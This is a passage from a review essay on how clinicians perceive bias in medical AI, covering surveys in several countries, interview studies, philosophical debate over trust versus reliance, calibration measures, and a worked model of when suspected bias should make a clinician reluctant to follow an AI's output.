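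The unwilling physicians' most common reasons were that they didn't understand AI well enough (84 of 144) and that they distrusted its accuracy (81 of 144). Among all 941 physicians, 81% said that proof of success in clinical practice would encourage them to use AI, and 73% said the same of a better fit with their workflow. These answers suggest uncertainty about whether the tools work at all more than fear of unequal treatment, though a physician who distrusts a model's accuracy may be thinking of its accuracy for certain patients.

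Stated willingness may also overstate actual use. The 146 physicians who weren't asked the question already had permission to use AI, and 77 of them (53%) used it, well short of the 82% of those asked who said they would if they could. The two groups were different people, and in 2023 some of the 146 may have had no tool that suited their work, but the gap is a reason not to treat the 82% as a forecast.

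Among the physicians willing to use AI, the most popular use was risk stratification, chosen by 79%. This means sorting patients by how likely they are to become ill or suffer complications. The product in Obermeyer's study did this kind of work, so many of these physicians hoped to use AI for the task with the best-documented case of racial bias.

The sampling limits how far the figures generalise. Ratnaparkhi's team emailed the coordinators of 4,405 training programmes to ask them to pass the survey on, and those at 645 programmes (14.6%) confirmed that they had. Nobody knows how many physicians received it, so there is no response rate. The team acknowledges that hospitals already interested in AI may be over-represented, which would raise the figure for willingness. The effect on the figure for bias is harder to guess, because enthusiasts may also have read more about bias. Physicians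 outside teaching hospitals could not take part. The answers are three years old, and by the AMA's count physicians' use of AI has nearly doubled since.

### Surveys in Canada, France and elsewhere

A much smaller Canadian survey found the same mixture of concern and enthusiasm a year earlier. In early 2022, Li, de Mestral and colleagues wrote to all 162 members of the national society for vascular surgery, and 50 replied (*Perceptions of Canadian vascular surgeons toward artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2022). Of these, 42% were concerned or very concerned about bias based on patients' demographics, and the same share were concerned or very concerned about errors that harm patients. Two-thirds were still excited about bringing AI into their specialty, and only one surgeon was concerned about doing so.

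Asked what would encourage them to use a model, 78% of the surgeons said it was important that the model not be biased. This figure measures a preference, while the earlier 42% measures a belief, and a surgeon can want an unbiased tool without suspecting that today's tools are biased. More surgeons wanted a gain in efficiency (88%), accurate predictions (84%) and ease of use (84%). Only one of the 50 respondents was Black and one Hispanic, so the survey can't show whether surgeons from groups that a biased model might harm worry more about bias.

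*Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Alati, Pigné and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,212 health professionals and 413 students in France, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025 through PulseLife, an online platform for health workers. Algorithmic bias was the most common reported concern (48.3%), followed by poor transparency and unreliable sources (41.0%), damage to the relationship with patients (38.6%) and data confidentiality (34.3%).

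These four concerns don't include plain error, so a French nurse who feared wrong answers may have ticked bias or transparency instead. Respondents could also skip questions, and the researchers calculated these percentages from all 1,625 people, which counts anyone who skipped the question as unworried. Of the French respondents, 47.6% also expected AI to improve diagnosis and 39.0% expected it to reduce medical errors. About 60% of those who answered a question on confidence were somewhat or very confident in using AI for diagnosis and patient care. As with the UCLA survey, no one knows how many people received the invitation.

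| Survey | Respondents | What counts as worry about bias | Share worried about bias | Share worried about error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues | 941 US academic physicians | Ticked "replicating human biases" | 62% | 79% |
| Stephenson and colleagues | 62 US mental health professionals | Ticked "hidden bias" | 67% | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 Canadian vascular surgeons | Concerned or very concerned about demographic bias | 42% | 42% |
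| Alati and colleagues | 1,625 French professionals and students | Ticked "algorithmic bias" | 48% | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 Chinese physicians | Agreed that flawed algorithms cause bias | 55% | 51% |
| Till and colleagues | 89 members of a European network | Very or extremely concerned about data bias | 37% | 80% |

In every survey in the table, a large minority or a majority of respondents worry about bias. Differences between surveys mean little, because ticking a concern on a list, agreeing with a statement and rating a concern are different measures. Comparisons within a survey are a little safer. Error worried more people than bias in both American surveys and the European one, though Till's team measured the two in different ways. In Canada and China, the figures for error and bias were about the same.

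Across the wider literature, bias is less prominent than these surveys suggest. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 surveys of physicians and trainees published between 2018 and 2024. In 60 of them, the researchers concluded that physicians were "cautiously optimistic" about AI. The review groups the influences on physicians' acceptance under five headings: their knowledge of AI, their involvement in its design, legal uncertainty, workflow, and the relationship with patients. Bias isn't one of them, and appears only in the introduction, in a list of known concerns.

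This may mean that physicians who worry about bias seldom give it as a reason for rejecting AI, which would fit the answers of the unwilling physicians in the UCLA survey. It may also mean only that few of the 115 survey teams asked about bias. Of the surveys, 101 were about AI in general and 14 about a particular application, and it is hard to say whether "AI in general" is biased. Every survey used a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to reach and chose to reply.

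### What clinicians say in interviews

Interviews describe the worry in more detail, though they involve fewer people. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies, mostly interviews and focus groups, with 238 clinicians in six countries. Clinicians raised bias in six of the studies. Some feared that developers had trained models mainly on data from one or a few demographic groups. One family doctor was uneasy about how people teach AI, because "some of those biases could leak in".

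This doctor thinks the bias comes from the people who build the model. Some patients in *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* also worried that developers would put their own biases into the training data. The worry is understandable, but neither the missed heart failure in the invented example nor the cost label in Obermeyer's study required a prejudiced developer. A clinician who thinks bias comes from programmers may be reassured by a diverse or well-meaning company, when the useful question is where the labels came from.

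Bogdanffy and colleagues group automation bias with bias in the training data. Clinicians in five of the studies feared that they or their colleagues would put the machine's answer ahead of their own reasoning. The reviewers rate their confidence in both findings as high, but the rating concerns whether clinicians hold these views, not whether the models are biased. The review stops at February 2024, and its oldest studies, from 2003 to 2013, are about software that didn't learn from data.

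In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, and interviewed 11 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Most of those surveyed worked in intensive care and emergency departments. An emergency physician said there was "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs, and a nurse thought that a model based on garbage would harm people. An intensive care physician expected harm in groups of patients "where we don't have a lot of data", since what holds for the majority may not hold for a minority. The same physician also worried about automation bias, with people treating the AI's answer as "golden".

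These remarks match two known sources of learned bias, faulty measurements and small groups. No interviewee quoted in the paper blames doctors' past prejudice, although the idea that models inherit it dominates public discussion. That may be chance, since there were only 11 interviewees, all at one hospital group. Fear of automation bias was widespread in the survey, where 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. Only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

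The Emory team also asked whether clinicians would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% would trust them somewhat or strongly. That share was 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The differences between the three lower figures were not statistically significant. Strong distrust rose from 2% for the stable patient to 7% for the deteriorating one and 12% for the patient in intensive care.

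Only the patient changed between these scenarios; the AI stayed the same. Respondents trusted it less when a mistake could kill, whatever they believed about bias in its training data, so perceived bias can be only one influence on trust. Darla and colleagues take the pattern to mean that clinicians want more human judgement in harder decisions. But in another part of their study, five clinicians working through a case of septic shock were sceptical of AI for the routine first steps, which a protocol already covers, and more open to it for complicated choices such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, but their responses suggest that clinicians also consider whether they need the help. The study used imagined patients and mock alerts, and several of the researchers work on a trial of a similar alert.

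### Where the belief comes from

None of these teams asked clinicians how they had come to expect bias, so the source of that expectation can only be inferred. Courses on AI can't be the main source. In the French survey, only 90 of the 1,366 people who answered a question on training had received any. At least 436 people with no training ticked algorithmic bias, even assuming that all 90 trained people and everyone who skipped the training question ticked it too. In Till's European network, 94% of respondents had no formal training in AI, and all but one respondent had some concern about data bias.

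Training may still increase this worry. Among the Chinese physicians, those with specialised AI training scored about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale of fairness concerns than those with none. Self-taught physicians did not differ from the untrained. The trained physicians were also more worried about misdiagnosis, privacy and legal liability, so the courses may teach caution in general, or cautious physicians may be more likely to take them. In France, people with training were more confident in using AI. Training could have both effects, since a course can teach people what a tool does well and for whom it works poorly.

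News and professional literature are a more likely source for most clinicians, and one study seems to have spread especially widely. A regulatory expert in Aquino's interviews described researchers who found that an algorithm was more likely to mislabel sick Black Americans as low risk, which sounds like Obermeyer's result. The technical expert in the Parkinson's workshops was almost certainly describing the same study, but said the model had prioritised patients "based on race". The product didn't use race, and its bias came from using cost as the label. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues describe this mechanism correctly when they discuss their respondents' fears. A clinician who heard the workshop version could conclude that deleting race from a model's inputs would make it fair.

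Doctors could draw the same wrong lesson from race-adjusted equations. Those who were uneasy about the kidney equation's multiplier for Black patients may have become uneasy about newer models too. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), an American study of 42 respondents, found a more accurate view, that healthcare algorithms may be biased whether or not they include race. None of these surveys tested whether doctors who remember the multiplier are more suspicious of machine learning, though this would be easy to do.

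Differences between roles are better documented, though the numbers are small. In Aquino's interviews, the few people who denied that medical AI has a bias problem were mostly developers, entrepreneurs and managers of screening programmes. One was a clinician, who argued that scans look alike whatever the patient's race and that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture". But a model that relies on a shortcut such as the chest drain can fail one group even if the disease looks the same in everyone.

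In 2021, Vorisek, Stellmach and colleagues asked 151 developers of medical AI, nearly all in Germany, how fair their own projects were (*Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*). Three of the 12 who worked in clinical settings rated their projects barely fair or not fair at all, as did 10 of the 104 in science and 1 of the 22 in industry. As in the interviews, people closer to patients were more critical, but this finding rests on three clinical respondents. Experience with the tools may also matter. Among Stephenson's mental health professionals, 11 of 18 AI users thought it could do a fair amount to reduce disparities in access to care, compared with 10 of 43 non-users. Using AI may have made them more optimistic, or people who were already optimistic may have tried it first. The larger surveys don't report worry about bias separately for doctors and nurses, or for senior and junior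 staff.

Roughly half of the French and Chinese respondents worried about bias, so the surveys give little support to the view that it is mainly an American problem. One entrepreneur whom Aquino's team interviewed held that view, seeing no evidence of bias in Australia and calling it "more of a concern in health systems like the US". Bias does rank differently among clinicians' concerns from country to country. Chinese physicians were more likely to object to the commercial use of patients' data (76.0%) and to unclear liability for an AI's mistakes (75.7%) than to biased algorithms, while French respondents chose bias more often than confidentiality. These rankings may reflect differences in medical culture, or only which options each team listed. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same question, with the same definition of AI, in several countries at once.

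## Trust, reliance and willingness to use

Many physicians in the UCLA survey feared that AI would repeat human biases but still said they would use it. Their willingness to use AI doesn't show how far they would trust a particular model, or whether its output would ever change one of their decisions. Research on medical AI often fails to separate willingness to use, trust and reliance, partly because "trust" has no settled meaning. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, researchers have used the word for a willingness, a belief, a feeling and the act of relying, and one analysis collected more than 300 definitions.

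Trusting a model means expecting it to serve one's patients well when one cannot fully check it. The same review describes an influential 1995 account by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust exists only where the person who trusts runs a risk. A radiologist who remeasures every tumour by hand after the software has measured it runs almost no risk, and so hardly needs to trust the software. Reliance is what a clinician does with the output, while willingness to use is only a stated intention, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire.

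Some definitions of trust include willingness to use a system. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) defined trust as both confidence in a system's recommendations and willingness to act on them. This definition provides no separate term for cases where a nurse acts on a score she doubts.

### How the three come apart

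Schwartz's team interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two hospitals in the Boston area. Their patient lists included CONCERN, a tool that marks each patient green, yellow or red according to their risk of suddenly getting worse. Many said they would probably rely more on such a tool at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. The tool is no more accurate then, but clinicians have less knowledge of their own to check it against, so even those who distrust it during the day may follow it.

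Schwartz and colleagues also cite research in which physicians who did not trust a model's output still watched the patient more closely. This is a mild form of reliance, because the output changed what they did. All of this evidence is self-reported by clinicians in interviews, and Schwartz's participants knew that their interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team.

A clinician can also think well of a tool and never use it, so low use is weak evidence of distrust. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had worked with AI. Two said that even a very accurate program would go unused if it slowed them down, and one gave ten minutes per scan as an example. Often, clinicians don't have access to a tool at all. In *How do doctors perceive AI in their medical practice?*, an Italian survey of 193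 doctors and medical physicists by Sartori, Binelli and colleagues, most of those who did not use AI said that their workplace didn't have it.

Willingness to use is the easiest of the three to measure and the furthest from practice. Suppose a researcher asks a family doctor whether she would use an AI that predicts strokes, and her practice has no such product. She has to imagine one, and she may well imagine it as quick and accurate. If she says no because she fears bias, she is reporting what she expects of AI in general, since the model she imagines has no training data yet.

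### Hatherley's argument that nobody can trust an AI

Some philosophers, such as Hatherley (2020) in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. The paper is mainly about patients, who would come to depend on machines if AI outperformed their doctors, but the argument applies equally to clinicians.

On one account, trusting someone is more than relying on them. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and his plan depends on her doing so again. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and is confident that Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, will help when he goes to her. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

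Philosophers have explained the difference between trust and reliance in two main ways, and Hatherley uses both. The first explanation is based on motive. Russell Hardin holds that I trust you if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine, while Annette Baier and Karen Jones emphasize goodwill. Jane's habits have nothing to do with Stan's interests, whereas Dr Smith wants Brendan to get better. The second explanation is based on obligation. Trusting people means judging that they ought to do something, whereas relying on them means predicting that they will.

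Hatherley then argues that an AI system has no motives, and therefore no good ones, and that it cannot have obligations, because anyone with an obligation can be blamed for failing to meet it. If a model misses a disease and the patient dies, people blame the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician, not the model. One can be certain that the sun will rise tomorrow without trusting it to, and Hatherley concludes that calling an AI trustworthy can likewise only mean that it is reliable.

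Hatherley's argument that AI cannot be trusted assumes that trust requires goodwill or obligation, which critics dispute. In *Medical AI*, Mainz objects that AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust, and that trust doesn't by itself create obligations. Hatherley had already granted part of the second point, noting that asking a friend who is a dermatologist to take out your wisdom teeth does not oblige the friend to do it. Mainz adds that whether AI can be trusted hardly matters, since people mostly want medical AI to be reliable.

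Others use a thinner notion of trust. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, adopt an account by Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical AI means relying on it while checking less on whatever makes it reliable. The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a similar definition of trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a particular task. A radiologist who stops rereading the scans that the software calls normal trusts it in this sense, even if the software has no motives. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sides with Hatherley, arguing that an account of trust that leaves out both emotion and responsibility describes only reliance.

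Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means expecting a model to serve one's patients well, clinicians either have it or lack it, and researchers can ask about it in questionnaires. Hatherley could accept every such result and say that it measured confidence in the model's reliability rather than trust. Hatherley's argument is more useful for asking whom a clinician is worried about.

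### Trust in the people behind the tool

The main reply to Hatherley is that trusting a tool really means trusting people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats "trusting an AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Hanhart and Zohar apply this idea to clinicians. Developers choose the training patients, regulators license the product, and hospitals buy it and are supposed to monitor it. All of them make commitments they can break, so a clinician can properly trust or distrust them. The AI's output warrants only reliance, and only as far as the clinician has reason to think it valid for the patient being treated.

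Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, are wary of trusting the people behind medical AI as well. They write about the public, whom governments and technology companies have urged to trust medical AI. They think it is wrong to ask people to make themselves vulnerable to companies that have given them little reason for trust. They want laws, contracts and penalties to make the companies' conduct predictable first, after which trust may follow.

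Radiologists seem to judge an AI tool partly by who made it. Of the 18 Chupetlovska's team interviewed, 16 said the institution behind an AI system affected their trust, and they tended to prefer universities and non-commercial bodies to private companies. Two added that a developer's good reputation might persuade them to try a tool, but that whether they kept using it would depend on its accuracy.

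These views explain worry about bias differently. If Hatherley is right, a model cannot betray a patient, and the worry is only whether the model is as reliable for one group as for another, which good subgroup figures would settle. If trusting the tool means trusting people, the clinician would also want to know whether the developer considered what the label recorded, whether the company would publish a flaw if it found one, and whether anyone at the hospital is looking for flaws.

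A doctor can have reason to trust a manufacturer but not to rely on its product. The manufacturer of the care-management product confirmed that the product was racially biased and helped test a better label for it to predict. A doctor might reasonably have had a higher opinion of the company after that, but should not have relied on the old scores to identify the sickest Black patients.

Hanhart and Zohar give bias as one reason to keep the two apart. They argue that a radiologist's misses come from that person's tiredness and blind spots, while a model's misses affect whole subgroups of patients in every hospital that uses it. They are right about scale, but they understate how much doctors' errors also follow group lines. For example, emergency departments have given women fewer painkillers than men with similar pain.

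They also hold that published accuracy, official approval and adoption by a hospital, even taken together, do not warrant relying on an output for an individual patient. That is too strong. Doctors act every day on blood tests whose accuracy they know only from studies of groups, and if a test is right for 90% of similar patients, that is good reason for confidence in its result for the next one. The difficulty is deciding which patients count as similar. An accuracy figure from mostly White patients is a weaker reason for confidence when the next patient is Black, so a clinician worried about bias can ask specifically how accurate the tool is for Black patients.

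### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it is high where a model is reliable and low where it is not. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually compare what clinicians did with whether the model was right.

| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

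The over-reliance rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that clinicians follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, because a doctor who follows every output has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%, and a doctor who ignores the model has the reverse. The gap between how often clinicians follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong shows how well calibrated their reliance is.

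If a model may be biased, researchers need to count the table's four cells separately for each group of patients, since a clinician may be well calibrated for men and badly calibrated for women. In the invented heart-failure example, the model missed more women than men, so a calibrated doctor would be quicker to order a scan for an unflagged woman than for an unflagged man. Filling in the table also requires knowing when the model was right. If a woman with undiagnosed heart failure is recorded as healthy, a doctor who correctly suspects the condition and overrules the model will be counted as under-relying on it.

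The table also leaves out the clinician's reasons, which Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, think matter as much as the outcome. They argue that a person who trusts a good system for a bad reason, such as convenience, will probably trust a bad system just as readily. Distrust can also be right for the wrong reason, as with a doctor who avoided the care-management score because they mistakenly believed it used race.

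### Measuring it with agentic AI

An agentic model can use outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on a problem, and the user can see it doing so. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 315 cases with images, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks, to three versions of OpenAI's models in June 2025. These were o3 with its tools, o3 with the tools switched off, and the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning.

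Three physicians in the United States judged the results without being told which model had produced each one. They compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions, then ranked all three final answers by how willing they were to adopt them. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the answers against the reference solutions.

The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases (84%) but ranked its answer first in only 154 (49%). In 112 of those 265 cases they ranked another model's answer first, so physicians can evidently prefer a model's reasoning without choosing its answer, even within one sitting.

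| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | about 205 | about 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers | about 110 | about 70 |
| Right answers not ranked first ("AI aversion") | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The agentic model looks far better calibrated, since physicians ranked about 95% of its right answers first and 24% of its wrong ones. For the version without tools, the shares were 47% and 27%. Yan and colleagues found a highly significant difference when they combined over-reliance and under-reliance, but the 3.5-percentage-point difference in over-reliance alone could be due to chance.

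The result depends heavily on how the study defined reliance. The study counted an answer as trusted only if the physician ranked it first of three. No physician made an initial diagnosis, changed a decision or treated anyone. Yan and colleagues call the ranking "behavioral trust", but it records an intention, so it measures willingness to use.

Ranking also forces some of the errors, because physicians had to put exactly one answer first in each case. When both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to count as a correct answer that the physician distrusted, even if the physician would have adopted either. This must account for some of the 52.9%, though the published totals don't show how much. Physicians also could not reject every answer. Both versions of o3 were wrong in at least 135 of the 315 cases, and in those cases physicians had to rank a wrong answer first unless GPT-4o was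 right.

The scoring was also lenient. Each model could give up to five answers and counted as correct if any of them was right, so even when a model was scored as correct, a physician who acted on its first answer might have treated the wrong disease.

The study shows that a visible search and a cited guideline do not guarantee a correct answer. Of the 154 agentic answers that physicians ranked first, 49 (32%) were wrong. Yet citations were the most common reason for preferring the agentic model's reasoning (45% of those cases), while the most common reason for rejecting it was that it went in circles (42%). None of the listed reasons concerns how the model treats different groups of patients, and the study leaves equity for later work. Newer models would probably get more of these cases right, but a forced ranking would distort their rates too.

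### Where worry about bias sits

In a 2015 review of 127 studies of people working with automated systems, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, before any experience with a particular one. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload or task difficulty. Learned trust comes from the system's past performance and what the user knows about the system.

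Most of the worry about bias in surveys belongs to the dispositional layer of trust, because the questions are about "AI" and many respondents have no particular model in mind. Only one of Schwartz's 17 clinicians raised fairness, a physician who wanted studies of whether the machine was "systemically racist or classist". The physician doubted machine learning in general and was asking for evidence that could turn that doubt into learned trust or distrust of a particular tool.

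The worry can also depend on the patient. A doctor may accept a sepsis score for an elderly White man but hesitate over the same score for a young Black woman, because the doctor thinks models work poorly for her group. Trust also varies by patient for other reasons, and the Emory clinicians trusted an unchanged AI less for sicker patients.

Experience with a tool may not correct a mistaken worry about bias or confirm a sound one, because of how clinicians learn about the tool. Schwartz's participants judged CONCERN mainly by whether its colour matched their own impression of the patient, trusting it more when it did and less when it did not. This is a fair check for random errors but a poor one for bias that a model has learned from clinicians, since staff with the same bias will agree with the model. CONCERN works from nurses' notes and how often they record vital signs. If nurses worried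 less about some group of patients and wrote less about them, the tool would tend to show those patients as green, and the nurses would not notice an error.

According to Hanhart and Zohar, radiologists question a model when it contradicts them, but become more confident and look no further when it agrees. Months of smooth use could therefore reduce a clinician's worry about bias without providing any evidence that the model is unbiased.

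### Reliance as a yardstick

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers judging clinical tools depend too heavily on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the model was trained for. Most evaluations use these measures, which are based on the assumption that a clinician looks at an output and either accepts or rejects it.

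Clinicians often neither accept nor reject a recommendation outright. They may follow part of it, or it may prompt an idea of their own. A tool may also be used differently in an experiment than on the ward, where an alert can arrive after the doctor has already placed the order. The model usually handles only part of the clinician's task, so a wrong diagnosis from it might still lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. A tool may also help in other ways, such as by making it easier for a doctor to explain a decision to a colleague. Sivaraman's team would rather have radiologists write their diagnosis in their own words, as they do for real patients, than count how often they accept the software's. The team would still measure trust and reliance where these measures suit the task.

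One physician in Schwartz's study described a yellow warning that had appeared only because a patient needed a lot of paperwork that day, but was still glad of the reminder to see what had been going on. In the two-by-two table, this is over-reliance. Every false alarm takes time from other patients, so it wasn't a success, but it differs from giving a patient a drug they don't need.

The criticism applies most to alerts and chatbots, whose output clinicians can use in many ways, and least to a yes-or-no reading of a scan. It also matters for research on bias. A doctor who suspects that a risk score underestimates Black patients' risk may leave a Black patient's low score unchanged but book the next appointment in two weeks instead of six months. A study that recorded only whether the doctor accepted the score would count this as reliance and miss the effect of the suspicion.

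## How a belief about bias turns into reluctance

The UCLA survey showed that people can believe a model is biased without rejecting it. The belief leads to reluctance only if it gives a clinician a reason to hold back. There are several such reasons, and evidence that removes one may not remove another.

### A chain from bias to behaviour

In *Algorithmic bias*, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei (2022), who work in information systems, proposed that bias changes behaviour through perceived fairness. In their framework, when an algorithm's output puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason, users come to see the algorithm as unfair and then become less willing to accept its recommendations or keep using it.

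The strength of each link depends on the user, the task, the technology, the organisation and its wider environment. For example, a recruiter with scruples may recognise that hiring software is biased and stop using it, while a prejudiced recruiter may use its biased output to justify an unfair decision. Bias in a model can therefore increase reliance among people who share the bias.

Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei based the framework on 56 papers published between 2010 and 2019, few of which had collected data on the question, and did not test it themselves. Their main examples come from hiring, lending and policing, and the framework fits medicine less well. A recruiter can see that a shortlist contains no women, but a doctor gets one score for one patient, which rarely reveals a pattern. A clinician who thinks a model is biased has probably inferred it from what she has heard about AI, so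 in medicine the chain usually starts with perceived bias, whether or not the model is biased.

The framework also models every effect of bias as working through fairness, but a clinician can be reluctant to use a model for reasons that have little to do with fairness. She may think the model is more likely to be wrong about her patient, or feel that using it would make her party to an injustice. She may be unwilling to use one she cannot check for bias, or expect to be blamed if it harms someone.

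### When the model may be wrong for this patient

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 85% of cases, a clinician working alone is right in 78%, and she must choose between their answers. She thinks there is a probability p that the model is 20 points less accurate for this patient's group, which would make it right in only 65% of that group's cases. If she follows the model, her chance of being right is 85% minus p times 20 points, which is better than 78% as long as p is below 0.35.

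Counting mistakes gives the same result. Over 100 patients from the group, ignoring the model leads to seven fewer correct diagnoses if it is unbiased, and following it leads to 13 fewer if it is biased. The clinician can therefore believe there is a one-in-three chance of severe bias and still serve this patient slightly better by following the model.

The break-even probability is the model's lead over the clinician divided by the suspected shortfall, so it depends heavily on how large she thinks the bias would be.

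| Suspected shortfall for the group | Model's accuracy if she is right | Follow the model if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | Any value |
| 10 points | 75% | 0.70 |
| 20 points | 65% | 0.35 |
| 40 points | 45% | 0.175 |

If the shortfall is smaller than the model's seven-point lead, she has no reason to reject the model on accuracy grounds, even if she is certain of the bias. Measured gaps vary widely. In the Boston sepsis data, sensitivity differed by six points across racial groups and by 32 points between the oldest and youngest patients. Health Education England, then responsible for training England's health workforce, cites a skin-disease classifier that was right in only 17% of cases when researchers tried it on patients in sub-Saharan Africa. Few of its training images showed dark skin, and many diseases common in the region were rare in the images or missing from them.

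The calculation simplifies a real decision. A clinician seldom has to choose between two answers, because she can order another test, ask a colleague or treat the model's answer as one piece of evidence among several. The calculation also counts all errors as equally bad. If the 20 extra errors were all missed cancers, and she thought each was twice as bad as an ordinary error, the break-even value of p would fall to 0.175.

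It also assumes that her own 78% accuracy holds for this group. She should follow the model whenever she expects it to be more accurate than she is, so if she is right only 73% of the time with these patients, she should follow it until p reaches 0.6.

The value of p is the hardest to supply. It has to describe this model and this group of patients, but most surveys are about "AI" in general. It also has to be the clinician's belief before she sees the model's answer. Her choice matters only when she and the model disagree, and disagreement is weak evidence that the model does badly with this group, so her suspicion should have risen a little by the time she decides.

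A clinician who worries only about accuracy should be reluctant to follow the model only for patients in groups where she thinks it performs poorly. Good accuracy figures for those groups should end her reluctance.

### Injustice, opacity and blame

Accuracy figures may not satisfy a clinician who worries about taking part in an injustice. Suppose she is right about 78% of both men and women, and a new model is right about 90% of men and 80% of women. Following the model would make her more accurate for both groups, so concern about accuracy gives her no reason to refuse it. But the model creates a ten-point gap between men and women where there was none. She may object to that gap, or to lending her authority to a product whose makers accepted it. Either objection applies to the whole tool, so she might refuse to use it even for men. Of the possible reasons for reluctance, this one best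 fits Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's framework.

Opacity creates a different problem because the clinician has no estimate of p. Health Education England interviewed people about what affects clinicians' confidence in AI, and the interviewees were particularly concerned about bias and how it affects performance for different patients. They also said that there was no universally accepted way to test a healthcare AI product for bias, and that most health workers did not know enough to ask useful questions about how a model was designed. Testing may have improved since the page was published in April 2023.

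A clinician in this position might treat the unknown as a moderate risk and keep using the tool, or refuse to use it until someone has tested it. Refusing would deprive her patients of some benefit if the model turned out to be good. Unlike an objection to injustice, her reluctance would end if a credible test found no bias.

A clinician's fear of blame depends on how other people would treat her mistakes, and it can outweigh everything else. In the example above, the model makes 15 errors per 100 patients and the clinician makes 22. If she expects an error made by following the model to count against her one and a half times as heavily as an error of her own, the model's 15 errors weigh as much as 22.5 of hers. She would protect herself best by ignoring the model, even if she were certain it was unbiased. If instead she expected heavier blame for overriding it, she would protect herself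 best by following it until p reached 0.9. Either choice could be against the patient's interest, and which one she leans toward will depend partly on the liability rules where she works.

Surveys show that many physicians have such worries, but not how the worries combine. In *Exploring Physicians' Willingness to Integrate Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 297 Jordanian physicians, the most common concern was that algorithms developed in one culture may not work well in another (71.7%), which is a worry about accuracy. Almost as many physicians (70.4%) were concerned about who would be responsible for medical errors involving AI, and fewer (58.2%) about equitable access for patients, which the researchers connect with possible bias.

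Of the 201 physicians surveyed for *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 33.8% chose bias as a key ethical concern, 25.4% chose privacy, 20.9% patient autonomy and 19.9% liability. In addition, 38.8% believed that physicians should be held accountable for errors that result from using AI. A physician who fears bias and also expects to be held accountable for errors has two reasons to be reluctant to use AI, but the published percentages don't show how many physicians held both views.

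### The Bentley University study

In a small study, *Algorithmic Bias from the Perspectives of Healthcare Professionals*, Xu and Babaian (2025) asked health workers what they would do about a biased algorithm. They used Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's framework to design a survey and, in parallel, interviewed eight health professionals in the north-eastern United States.

The survey went to 20 employees of a large Boston-area hospital who were taking a healthcare analytics course as part of an executive business degree, and 19 replied. Eight had clinical jobs, such as physician or nurse, and the rest worked in administration, support, IT and technical roles. Respondents took the survey in spring 2024, after the course had covered machine learning, and rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

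| Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Abandon an algorithm whose results contain errors | 2.7 |
| Avoid an algorithm whose results are biased | 3.3 |
| Avoid an algorithm whose results are unfair | 4.0 |
| Still use the algorithm if it performs well | 3.4 |
| Treat its results as recommendations and make the final decision oneself | 4.4 |
| Results biased against a social group are unfair to that group | 4.1 |
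| Leave out age, sex and race to prevent unfair results | 2.4 |

Respondents leaned against abandoning an algorithm for making errors, but clearly favoured avoiding an unfair one. The two ratings differed by 1.3 points, which suggests that respondents objected to unfairness itself, since the ratings should have been close if they cared only about accuracy. Even so, they leaned towards using an algorithm that performs well despite such flaws.

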